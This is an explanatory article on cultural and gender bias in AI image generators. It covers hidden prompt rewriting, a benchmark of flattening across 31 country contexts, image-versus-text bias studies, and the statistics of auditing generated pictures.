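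Even the basic comparison is missing for feathers. It would require counting how many training pictures captioned "Native American" show feathers, then doing the same for pictures generated at several guidance settings.

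## What does the hidden rewriting of prompts add?

When a prompt names a country, the language model that rewrites it often adds landmarks, landscapes and traditional dress. Researchers asked DALL·E 3, in Arabic, for a person doing sports in Egypt. OpenAI's system replaced the request with an English paragraph about someone running beside the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids in the background. The rewrite of a request for an opposition politician in Australia added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree.

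Both examples come from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, an audit by Aleksandra Urman and colleagues that collected the rewritten prompts as well as the pictures. Once the rewritten prompt includes a koala, the image model is following an instruction rather than filling in an unspecified detail, so a model that follows prompts better will draw the koala more reliably.

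### Why companies rewrite prompts

In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the prompts that went to DALL·E 3, according to OpenAI. This was partly because of how the company trained the image model. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected that older models ignored parts of a prompt because their training captions were inaccurate, so they trained on long, highly descriptive captions written by another model. Few users write prompts that detailed. The website Why Try AI explains that DALL·E 3 therefore tends to draw better pictures from elaborate prompts, and that GPT-4 expands short ones for this reason.

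Google's rewriter likewise adds detail to improve the pictures, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* also lists safety and more diverse pictures as aims of the rewriting for DALL·E 3 on its cloud service. DALL·E 3's rewritten version of "a family", for example, gave each of the five members a different ethnicity. Some developers train a language model specifically to rewrite prompts, and *PromptEnhancer* (2026) describes a training set of 485,119 examples for one such model.

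Rewriting can make results worse when the user already knows what the picture should look like. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study with 1,891 participants, whose tasks included reproducing a target picture. On that task, automatic rewriting removed 58 percent of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2.

### What the user can see

People who use these generators on the web typically can't see the rewritten prompt or turn the rewriting off. Developers who connect their own software to the generators have more access, depending on the company. OpenAI's *Image generation* tells developers where to find the rewritten prompt. Google Cloud lets them turn the rewriting off, but returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Microsoft did not let customers turn it off for DALL·E 3.

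Researchers can also lose access to the rewritten prompts. Urman's team had planned to audit xAI's generator, but around March 2026 the company began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt. The sample response in *Grok Imagine Image*, fal's guide to using the generator through its service, shows the same empty field.

Asking the system to leave a prompt alone doesn't always work. In a forum thread titled *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer told DALL·E 3 that the prompt was already detailed enough, then asked for an acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees. The rewritten prompt compared the leaves to knights guarding a castle. The developer also tried another wording, which left the prompt unchanged.

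### A benchmark of 8,960 prompts

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts, such as "a living room", to find out what rewriting adds for different countries. The prompts covered 14 subjects, including housing, policing, religion and fashion, with 20 prompts for each. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds worked on the list to avoid assuming a Western setting.

The team then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language people use there. Native speakers checked the translations. Swiss prompts were in German, French and Italian, and Indian prompts were in English and Hindi. This produced 31 pairings of language and place, which the team calls contexts, in 15 languages. Including the 280 originals, there were 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts.

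The team sent each prompt to three commercial systems: DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. With GPT Image 1.5, they could choose the model that rewrote the prompts, and they picked GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI language model, partly to save money.

Imagen 4 blocked none of the prompts, but DALL·E 3 blocked many about politics. It blocked 72 percent of the political prompts for China, compared with less than 17 percent for the English-speaking contexts. A blocked prompt returns no rewritten text, so DALL·E 3's results for China leave out most of the political prompts.

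### How far does a country's name move the prompt?

The study's first score measures markedness. It compares the rewritten prompt for a context with the rewritten version of the same English prompt without a place:

markedness = 1 − cos(*rewrite without a place*, *rewrite with a place*)

If the two rewritten versions of "a living room" have a cosine similarity of 0.70, the markedness is 0.30. Each context's score is the average over its prompts.

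The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts were close behind. Any two systems would agree about 80 percent of the time on which of two random contexts was more marked.

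A high score is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Finland should differ from one with no location. Even a rewritten prompt that only repeated the words "in Finland" would differ from the baseline. The useful result is that when a user leaves out the country, the rewriter produces a prompt closer to its American version than to any other.

### Ten words in nearly every prompt

Flattening is the reduction of a culture to a few signs that appear whatever the subject. To measure it, the team listed the words the rewriter had added, leaving out the names of countries, cities and famous sights. They scored each word by how often it appeared in one context and how rarely in the others. A word such as "fondue" scores high for Switzerland, while "smiling" would score low everywhere.

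The flattening score is the average of two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of a context's added vocabulary that is distinctive to it. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words. The score is the average of the two. If 18 percent of the added words are distinctive and 90 percent of the prompts gained at least one of the top ten, the score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

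Swiss and Nordic contexts had the highest scores. All three Swiss contexts consistently scored above 0.48, and Finland with prompts in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5. Only 15 to 22 percent of the vocabulary in these contexts was distinctive, but one of the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

The 96 percent figure counts every Swiss prompt that gained at least one of ten words, so a single word such as "chalet" could be much less common. If each word appeared independently in a quarter of the prompts, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. Even so, these words appear often for a list of topics that includes politics and advertising.

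The four most distinctive words that rewriting added, from Urman and colleagues:

| Context | DALL·E 3 | GPT Image 1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, palm, arab, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel | picado, papel, talavera, mural | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alps, alpine, mountain, snow | alps, chalet, snow, alpine |
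| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

"Papel" and "picado" together make *papel picado*, the cut-paper bunting that Mexicans hang at celebrations. "Sombrero" was among the ten most distinctive words for Mexico in DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4, but not in GPT Image 1.5.

The study distinguishes flattening from stereotyping, since a narrow vocabulary might still avoid clichés. The researchers judged whether the vocabulary was stereotypical by reading the word lists, without asking people from the 31 contexts. This judgement is easy for "pyramid" and "sombrero" but harder for "birch" in Finland, where the trees are common.

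### Does rewriting change the picture?

In the three commercial systems, on average, 33 to 46 percent of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. This overlap doesn't show whether the rewriting or the image model was responsible, because an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt whether or not the prompt mentions them.

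To test whether rewriting prompts causes flattening, Urman and colleagues used two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, FLUX.2 and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each model generated images from the original prompts and from GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions, with all other settings unchanged. The prompts were in English and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Another model wrote descriptions of the images, and the team calculated flattening from those descriptions.

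Flattening in descriptions of the pictures:

| Country | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so these figures appear to be the sum of prevalence and spread. Halving them would make them comparable with the earlier scores without changing the percentage increases.

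Flattening rose in all eight comparisons, but the United Kingdom accounts for about half of the total increase in Stable Diffusion XL and 80 percent of it in FLUX.2. Without the United Kingdom, FLUX.2's average rises only from 0.85 to 0.88. The team did not test the increase for statistical significance because four countries are too few.

The counts of individual words are more convincing, because longer prompts might change pictures in many ways, but length alone wouldn't add a flag. In descriptions of FLUX.2's British pictures, "union", as in the Union Jack, rose from 11.7 to 40.1 percent. "Desert" rose from zero to 14.3 percent for Australia, and "suburban" from 1.8 to 12.9 percent for the United States.

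India was a partial exception because the image models already included markers of Indian culture when given the original prompts. FLUX.2 drew bindis, dhotis and curry before rewriting, and rewriting added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli, the patterns people make on floors with coloured powder. A rewriter can also replace one assumption with another. The word "unpaved" appeared in 6.7 percent of the descriptions of Stable Diffusion XL's Indian pictures before rewriting and in none afterwards.

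The experiment shows that rewriting can make pictures more stereotypical, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in products people use. ChatGPT may use a larger language model than GPT-5.4 nano, and its image model is not one of the two tested. The products have also changed. OpenAI's current *Image generation* guide lists GPT Image 1.5 among earlier models, and Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026.

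### Hidden instructions in open models

In some open generators, a language model reads the user's prompt together with a fixed instruction from the developer, called a system prompt. It then passes an embedding, rather than a rewritten prompt, to the part that draws the image. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues tested whether system prompts add assumptions about people. When they converted the embeddings for neutral prompts such as "A botanist" back into text, the text often contained gendered words. Removing the system prompt made such words much rarer.

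The pictures changed far less. The team scored imbalance in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance from 0 (an even mix) to 1. Without the system prompt, the average fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for the generator Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5, though SANA's gender score rose slightly.

These results don't contradict the Union Jack example, because Park and colleagues removed an instruction but left the language model in place, and they measured who appeared in the picture, not the flags or landscapes around them. Their study does show that removing a bias from the text may leave most of it in the picture.

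### The country or the language?

In the benchmark, prompts that named Finland were written in Finnish or Swedish, while prompts that named no place were in English. Markedness therefore combines the effect of the country with the effect of the language. The United States and the United Kingdom had an advantage because their prompts stayed in English.

Language alone can affect a picture. Holtermann and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing a single letter in a prompt with a lookalike from another script could add elements of the culture that uses that script to the image. In their own tests, the influence of the prompt's language grew stronger in the upper layers of the text encoder.

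The word lists suggest that what the rewriter adds depends more on the country than on the prompt's language. Nine of DALL·E 3's ten most distinctive words for Finland were the same for prompts in Finnish and in Swedish, and the lists for India in English and Hindi also shared nine. Germany was among the least marked contexts even though its prompts were in German. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, so any effect of the original language had to come through the rewriter's choice of words.

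For Switzerland, Urman and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They had the open models generate images from three versions of each prompt. The first was translated into German, French or Italian, the second was in English with "in Switzerland" added, and the third was GPT Image 1.5's rewrite of the second. Switching from the translation to English mostly changed ordinary details, such as billboards and stovetops. Rewriting added fondue, watchtowers and lederhosen, which are more typical of Bavaria and Austria.

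The Swiss case is evidence that rewriting has a separate effect from language, but the paper gives no figure for language alone, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Running all 31 contexts in English as well would have answered this for the whole benchmark.

### Why Switzerland and Finland?

Two of the richest countries in Europe showed the most flattening, while Romania and the United States were among those that showed the least. These results don't fit the view that flattening mainly affects marginalised cultures. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, found the least variation in pictures of people from the Global South.

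The way the study calculates the score may be part of the explanation. Suppose one context has a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90, while another has 0.50 for both. The ordinary average ranks the first higher, at 0.54 against 0.50. A geometric mean, the square root of the two shares multiplied together, would rank it lower, at 0.40 against 0.50. The team says it chose the ordinary average to penalise unbalanced scores, but of the two, only the geometric mean does so. The team found that the ranking mostly held with other thresholds and with longer or shorter word lists, but reports no check with a different average.

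The choice of which words to filter out also affects the word lists. The team removed "Matterhorn" and "Eiffel" as place names but kept regional labels such as "Nordic". Three of DALL·E 3's ten words for Finland were "northern", "nordic" and "scandinavian", which describe little more than the country's location. GPT Image 1.5's list included "henkil", apparently a fragment of *henkilö*, the Finnish word for "person".

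The method explains only part of the repetition, however, since the rewriters put snow into Finnish prompts about advertising and family life. Landscape probably spreads further than food or dress because it can be the background for almost any subject, including a politician, a dentist or a wedding. Ukraine and Romania had low spread, and many of their distinctive words were for embroidered clothes and dishes.

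A high score also doesn't show what kind of image the rewriter repeats. A Swiss lawyer in front of a chalet and an Egyptian one in front of a pyramid might count equally, although "pharaonic", unlike "alpine", places a present-day country in the ancient past. The benchmark also includes few of the groups that the marginalisation argument is about. Cameroon is its only context in sub-Saharan Africa, Mexico is its only one in Latin America, and none of its 31 contexts is an Indigenous people.

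## How does bias in images differ from bias in text?

A sentence about a person can leave out what the person looks like, but a realistic picture usually can't. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, give the example "The doctor administered the test", which contains no hint of the doctor's gender. Anyone who illustrates it has to settle:

- the doctor's apparent gender, age, skin colour, build, hair and expression
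- whether the doctor wears a white coat, surgical scrubs or ordinary clothes
- whether the patient is visible and, if so, all the same features again
- what the test involves, such as a needle, an eye chart or a sheet of questions
- what the room is like, including how rich it looks and which country it suggests

The difference is one of degree. An artist can leave details out by showing the doctor from behind, or only a pair of gloved hands. Some languages also force the writer to specify gender. In Spanish, the doctor is normally *el médico* or *la médica*, though the sentence still leaves out the doctor's age, the coat and the room.

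When a language model has to choose a detail such as a person's gender, its text shows the same kind of assumption as a picture. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of how language models assign parental duties, describes an experiment by Ghosh and Caliskan in which ChatGPT had to replace gender-neutral pronouns with "he" or "she". It tended to use "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. The model had already learned this association, but neutral pronouns would have hidden it.

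### One picture, many assumptions

A writer can qualify a statement with "for example", "some" or "usually". Pictures have no equivalent, so a picture of one possible doctor looks just like a picture of the typical doctor. A caption can add the qualification, but the qualification is lost when someone copies the picture without the caption.

A picture also presents its details together, so they are harder to change separately. In text, a reader who objects to "he" can point to the word, and an editor can change it to "they" without rewriting the sentence. An editor can't make a face neutral in the same way, because even an androgynous face has an age and a skin colour.

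Words are also easier to count than the features of an image. Software can search thousands of stories for "he" and "she", but it can't search photographs that way, so Guilbeault's team hired 6,392 people to label the faces in its pictures.

Text can state a generalisation outright, so the sentence "Nurses are women" is biased on its own. A picture of one female nurse is just one example, so bias in pictures shows up only when someone counts across many pictures, as Girrbach and colleagues did.

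### A million pictures and 100 billion words

The largest comparison of images and text used search results, not generated pictures. Guilbeault's team took 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse", "neighbour" and "banker", from WordNet, a database of English words. In August 2020, they collected the first 100 Google Images results for each. More specific searches, such as "female doctor", and pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb brought the total to more than one million.

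Three people labeled each face as male or female, and the majority decided. Each category then received a score:

image score = share of men − share of women

A score of 1 means that every face is a man's, and −1 means that every face is a woman's. If 57 percent of the faces are men's and 43 percent are women's, the score is 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14.

For text, the team used embeddings of words, which a program had learned from more than 100 billion words of Google News. Words that often occur together have similar embeddings. The team measured how close each category was to five male words ("man", "his", "he", "male" and "boy") and to the five matching female words:

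text score = closeness to the male words − closeness to the female words

The team could calculate both scores for 2,986 categories. The average was 0.14 in images and, after rescaling, 0.03 in text, so the team describes the male bias as more than four times stronger in images. Men were the majority in images for 62 percent of categories, and the text leaned male for 56 percent. Categories associated with women also had more extreme scores in images than in text.

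Images also exaggerated the share of men in real jobs. Across the 685 occupations the team matched with US labour statistics, the average score was 0.15 in images and 0.08 in the statistics. These scores can be compared directly because both describe shares of people. The average occupation had about 57.5 percent men in the images and 54 percent in reality. In text, the average score was zero.

When the team asked 2,500 people which gender they associated with each category, images nevertheless matched their answers more closely than text did. On average, images overstated the male lean in those answers by 0.025, and text understated it by 0.084.

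### Do 0.14 and 0.03 measure the same thing?

Both averages are on scales from −1 to 1, but a given score means different things on each. The raw text scores ran only from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy". The team stretched the female (negative) and male (positive) sides separately to reach −1 and 1, so a raw score of 0.066 became about 0.066 / 0.33 = 0.20.

After this step, a score of 1 in text means "as male as the word 'guy'", while in images it means that every face is a man's. The text score isn't a proportion, so "four times stronger" has no exact meaning. Every male text score also depends on how male "guy" scored. If the list had not included "guy" and the most male word had scored 0.22, the same raw score of 0.066 would have become 0.30.

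The rescaling multiplied male scores by about 3 and female scores by about 2.4. This made text look slightly more male and narrowed the gap with images, so it did not favour the team's conclusion.

The team also repeated the comparison with other ways of rescaling, other lists of male and female words, and several other language models, including GPT-3. It used news from 2021 to 2023 and ran the image searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto. Images were more biased than text each time, so the direction of the result is unlikely to depend on one choice of method. The size of the gap remains uncertain because all these checks still compare closeness between words with a share of people.

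The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Men were the majority in 80 percent of the categories in its pictures, while a model trained on text leaned male in between 54 and 59 percent. *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"* (Bri and Bayer, 2024) points out that this model was not trained on Wikipedia alone. About 4.3 billion of its 5.6 billion words appear to have come from an archive of news agency reports, so the comparison was mostly between Wikipedia's pictures and news text.

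Women are sometimes better represented in pictures than in words. *Women Are Seen More than Heard in Online Newspapers*, which used software to analyse articles from hundreds of outlets, found that women made up a larger share of the people in images than of those mentioned in text. The result can depend on which pictures and text researchers compare.

### What people believed after searching

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment, which 423 people in the United States completed in March 2022. One group used Google Images to find and upload a picture for each of 22 occupations, and another used Google News to find and upload a written description of each. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. All participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

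This part of the study avoids the problem with the scales, because people labeled both the pictures and the descriptions as female, male or neutral. The pictures scored 0.42 higher on how strongly they were associated with one gender. Much of the gap probably comes from descriptions that didn't mention gender and so counted as zero. Including them is reasonable because text can leave gender out.

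Participants who had searched for pictures then gave more gendered ratings, on average 0.06 further from zero than those of the text or control group. The text and control groups hardly differed from each other. The average difference was small, but it was much larger for some occupations. The rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

Pictures may have a stronger effect even when the text does mention gender. Participants who uploaded gendered pictures gave ratings with an average strength of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for those who uploaded gendered descriptions of the same occupations. This evidence is weaker than the main result because participants chose what to upload, but the difference remained after the team adjusted for how gendered the uploads were.

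The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories, in this case men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group but did not differ statistically significantly from the text group. Three days later, only the image group still differed from the control group. The team calls these results suggestive, partly because researchers dispute the test's reliability. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a small, immediate change in stated beliefs than of a lasting one.

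*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, a later study by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Nine language models trained on online text also associated women with youth, so this assumption is not limited to images.

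In a new experiment with 459 participants, people who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed a lower age for workers in the occupation than the control group did, by 1.75 years on average. Those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher than the control group. The experiment had no text group, so it doesn't show whether pictures influence beliefs about age more than words do.

### A bear without a gender

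Text that leaves gender out is not necessarily balanced. For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington asked six language models to continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. They collected 23,800 stories, using seven animals and four places, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

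In 57.2 percent of the stories, the animal had no gender. The model called it "it" or repeated "the bear". The animal was male in 40.6 percent and female in 2.2 percent.

Gender of the animal, with the last column calculated from the study's figures:

| Author of the story | No gender | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
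| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

The last row comes from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued almost the same story. Finkley and her co-authors conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. But the survey used only the river setting, where the models made 2.8 percent of the animals female. In that setting, the difference between models and people is nearly fivefold.

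The researchers suspect that developers encourage neutral language to avoid gender bias. Walsh acknowledges in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that outsiders can't confirm this, because most of the models are proprietary. Whatever the cause, the neutral stories hide how rarely the models make an animal female, and someone reading a single story about "the bear" would have no reason to notice.

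When a story has pictures, as the ten-page stories from Google's Gemini Storybook do, the pictures can suggest a gender that the words leave out. A bear is easier to leave ungendered than a doctor, since an unclothed cartoon bear need not look male or female, but clothes and accessories can suggest a gender. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an analysis of about 300 children's books, gives the example of *But Not the Hippopotamus*. The text of this 1982 picture book never gives the bear or the hare a gender, but the illustrations show both wearing bow ties.

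Finkley's team did not study illustrations, so it is unknown how often an image generator would give a neutral bear a bow tie or a hair ribbon. An audit of such a tool would need to record the gender in the text and in the picture separately, because an audit of the text alone would count the bow-tied bear as neutral.

### Text and pictures from the same companies

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test designed for written stories to compare text and images more directly. Each prompt describes two people, such as a truck driver and an optometrist, and an event in which one of them fails to help, without specifying which. The researchers used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, and asked for a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic.

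Researchers labeled each result as stereotypical, counter-stereotypical or neutral. Of the photographs from four commercial models, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, 25.9 percent were stereotypical, compared with 35.5 percent of the storyboards and 44.1 percent of the comics.

The researchers conclude that comics and storyboards make bias more visible, which seems right. They also suggest that these formats amplify stereotypes, but the figures support that less clearly, because neutral results became much rarer at the same time. If everything that was neither stereotypical nor neutral was counter-stereotypical, as the three labels imply, the averages look like this:

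| Format | Stereotypical | Neutral | Counter-stereotypical | Stereotypical share of non-neutral results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 62% | 12% | 69% |
| Storyboard | 36% | 38% | 27% | 57% |
| Comic | 44% | 18% | 38% | 54% |

Comics made it clear who had failed more often than photographs did, but the comics that did so were split more evenly between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical. More comics than photographs were stereotypical because fewer comics were neutral, not because the preference for the stereotype was stronger.

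The team gave the same kind of test to two language models from the same companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models' stories were stereotypical about as often as the photographs, but neutral about as often as the storyboards. By the same reasoning, the stories must have been counter-stereotypical more often than the photographs. This comparison covers only two language models, which are related to the image generators but did not make the pictures.

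*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested the same models on written prompts about people in social relationships, with no image, a blank image or a meaningful one. The direction of gender bias generally stayed the same with or without an image, but its size changed. Even a blank image gave different results from text alone. The experiment didn't test generated images, but it shows that much of the bias can come from the words alone.

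A system may also refuse to draw one group more often than another. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes an earlier audit in which violent pictures of men were easier to obtain than comparable pictures of women. Counting finished pictures without also counting refusals would miss this bias.

### Motives, excuses and résumés

The photographs in Park's study were often neutral because a photograph can't easily show who is incompetent or dependent. A picture of a truck driver has to show a face and a shirt, but it can leave the driver's character open. A story can describe the driver's character without mentioning the face or shirt, so text can express judgements about people more easily.

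The comics combined images and text. They showed the truck driver failing to help because of confusion or incompetence, but the optometrist failing because of a heavy workload. Only the driver's failure was presented as a personal fault. Counting who failed would miss this difference.

A picture can also contain a stereotype that is denied in the accompanying text. In one comic, the narration said that a man had lost a job opportunity "not only because of his facial tattoos". In a small test of video generators, Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver failed. The laughter expressed a judgement that neither the prompt nor a still picture could have contained.

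Bias of this kind is common in written stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compared bedtime stories that language models wrote for sons and for daughters. The stories for sons contained more agency (characters acting and achieving things), while the stories for daughters contained more communion (care and connection with others). McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, describe a similar pattern in responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to 112 story prompts. Men had plans and ambitions, while women had feelings and people to look after. This difference would be harder to see in a single image, because a portrait of a woman at a kitchen table could not show whether she had plans.

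Subtly biased text can be as hard to object to as a picture of an Indigenous American working outdoors. A bedtime story about a kind girl is fine on its own, and readers can see the bias only by comparing it with the stories that boys get.

Bias is even harder to see in résumés. In their study of age, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. For the same occupations, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. These details are written in words and figures that anyone can find and change, but nobody reading a single résumé would see anything wrong with the graduation date.

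## How well can software measure these assumptions across many images?

Software can estimate fairly well how often a generator draws something clearly visible, such as a woman. It is much less reliable for rare features and for ethnicity and nationality, and it can easily miss an assumption that nobody thought to look for.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a generator puts Native American office workers in feathered headdresses. An automated audit would take four steps:

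1. Write prompts that differ only in the group, such as "an accountant at work" and "a Native American accountant at work".
2. Run each prompt many times with the same settings, but with different starting noise.
3. Use software to detect which pictures contain a headdress.
4. Compare the share of headdresses with a reference, such as the share for the other prompt or in real photographs.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 2,000 faces generated by Stable Diffusion. Women made up 22.6 percent of the faces for the prompt "A photo with the face of one person", but 54.8 percent when "one person" was changed to "a person".

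The last step is easy for headdresses, since hardly any accountants wear them at work. It is harder for clothes that some people wear every day, such as national dress.

### How many pictures?

A generator gives a different picture each time, so the share in a sample differs from the true share by chance. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of pictures with the feature and *n* is the number of pictures. For a share of 50 percent, the margin is about 20 percentage points with 25 pictures, 5 with 400 and 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. Teo and his co-authors tried batches of 100 to 600 pictures and found that 400 gave a good balance between cost and accuracy. Comparing two prompts takes more pictures, because the margin for the difference between two such shares is about 7 points even with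 400 pictures for each prompt.

Small samples are more informative when the result is extreme. If all 25 accountants wear a headdress, the true share is unlikely to be below 89 percent. If none do, the true share could still be as high as 11 percent, but with none in 1,000 pictures, that upper limit falls to about 0.3 percent.

The cost of an audit grows quickly with the number of groups. Alsudais used one picture for each combination of 206 nationalities and five activities. Using 400 for each would take 206 × 5 × 400 = 412,000 pictures per generator, or $16,480 at an assumed price of 4 cents a picture. The researcher would have to pay again for every new version of the generator. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) counted about 56,240 text-to-image models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so an audit of 100 covers about 0.2 percent of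 them.

A large audit also produces more false alarms. Even if a generator treated every nationality alike, about 50 of 1,030 comparisons would look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A stricter threshold prevents most of these errors, but the audit needs even more pictures to detect a real difference.

### A detector that is right 90 percent of the time

Suppose 5 percent of the accountants wear a headdress, and the detector is right about 90 percent of the pictures with one and 90 percent of those without. It finds most of the few real headdresses, but it also reports one in 10 percent of the many pictures that have none:

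0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

The audit reports 14 percent, nearly three times the true share. The same detector gives quite different errors at other shares:

| True share | Real headdresses found | False alarms | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |

A detector like this makes rare features look more common and common ones look rarer. Generating more pictures doesn't correct this, because even a million would only make the 14 percent estimate more precise.

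Researchers can correct the figure if they know how often the detector errs:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real headdresses that the detector finds. In the example, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

Teo and colleagues tested this correction against human labels. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6 percent of the faces were women's. CLIP, with an average accuracy of 98.7 percent, gave an estimate of 20.3 percent, which the correction reduced to 18.7 percent. For StyleGAN2, an older face generator, a classifier with 97 percent accuracy gave an estimate of 61.0 percent women when the true share was 64.2 percent. This relative error of about 5 percent is larger than the fairness improvements of 0.32 to 2.35 percent that some earlier papers had reported.

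Correcting for these errors can change a conclusion. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, DeepFace classified 36.2 percent of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "a person" as women. If it misclassified a quarter of the women and none of the men, as it did with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the true share of women would be 0.362 / 0.75, or about 48 percent, and the male majority would almost disappear. This is only an illustration, because the error rates come from a different generator.

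The correction is also sensitive to the error rates. If the headdress detector's false alarm rate were 12 percent instead of 10, a reported 14 percent would mean a true share of 2.6 percent rather than 5. Someone therefore has to label many pictures by hand to estimate these rates, preferably pictures from the same generator and of the same groups.

### What face classifiers can tell

Audits of age, gender and race often use FairFace, a classifier that estimates all three from a face. Wei and colleagues tested it on photographs of real people before applying it to their generated faces. It was right 97 percent of the time for gender, 90 percent for race and 73 percent for age. Age accuracy was 86 percent on one set of photographs and lower on two sets that included children and teenagers. Most age errors were off by one age group.

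FairFace was much less accurate for Latino and Indian faces than for white, Black and Asian ones, so the team merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one category, "Others". In a follow-up test, 19 people identified white, Black and Asian faces with 89 to 97 percent accuracy but often confused the three merged groups with one another. The team concludes that the problem lies in judging these categories by appearance, not in FairFace itself. That is plausible, but an audit that uses "Others" can't show whether a generator draws Indians and leaves out Latinos.

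The team also tested FairFace on generated faces, using prompts such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female" and treating the prompt as the correct answer. Its labels matched the prompts at a high rate, especially for gender. But when a prompt names a group, the generator may draw that group's most typical face, which is probably easier to classify than the faces it draws for "a person".

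Wei's team did not count faces that the software could not find. They replaced those pictures with new ones, most often for "fearful," because several models drew people covering their faces with both hands.

Native Americans are not among the race labels that Wei's team lists for FairFace, or in the DeepFace results in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, which cover white, Latino Hispanic, Middle Eastern, Black and Asian. Software using these labels has to put a Native American face in another category, so the audit can't show whether a generator ever draws Native Americans unprompted.

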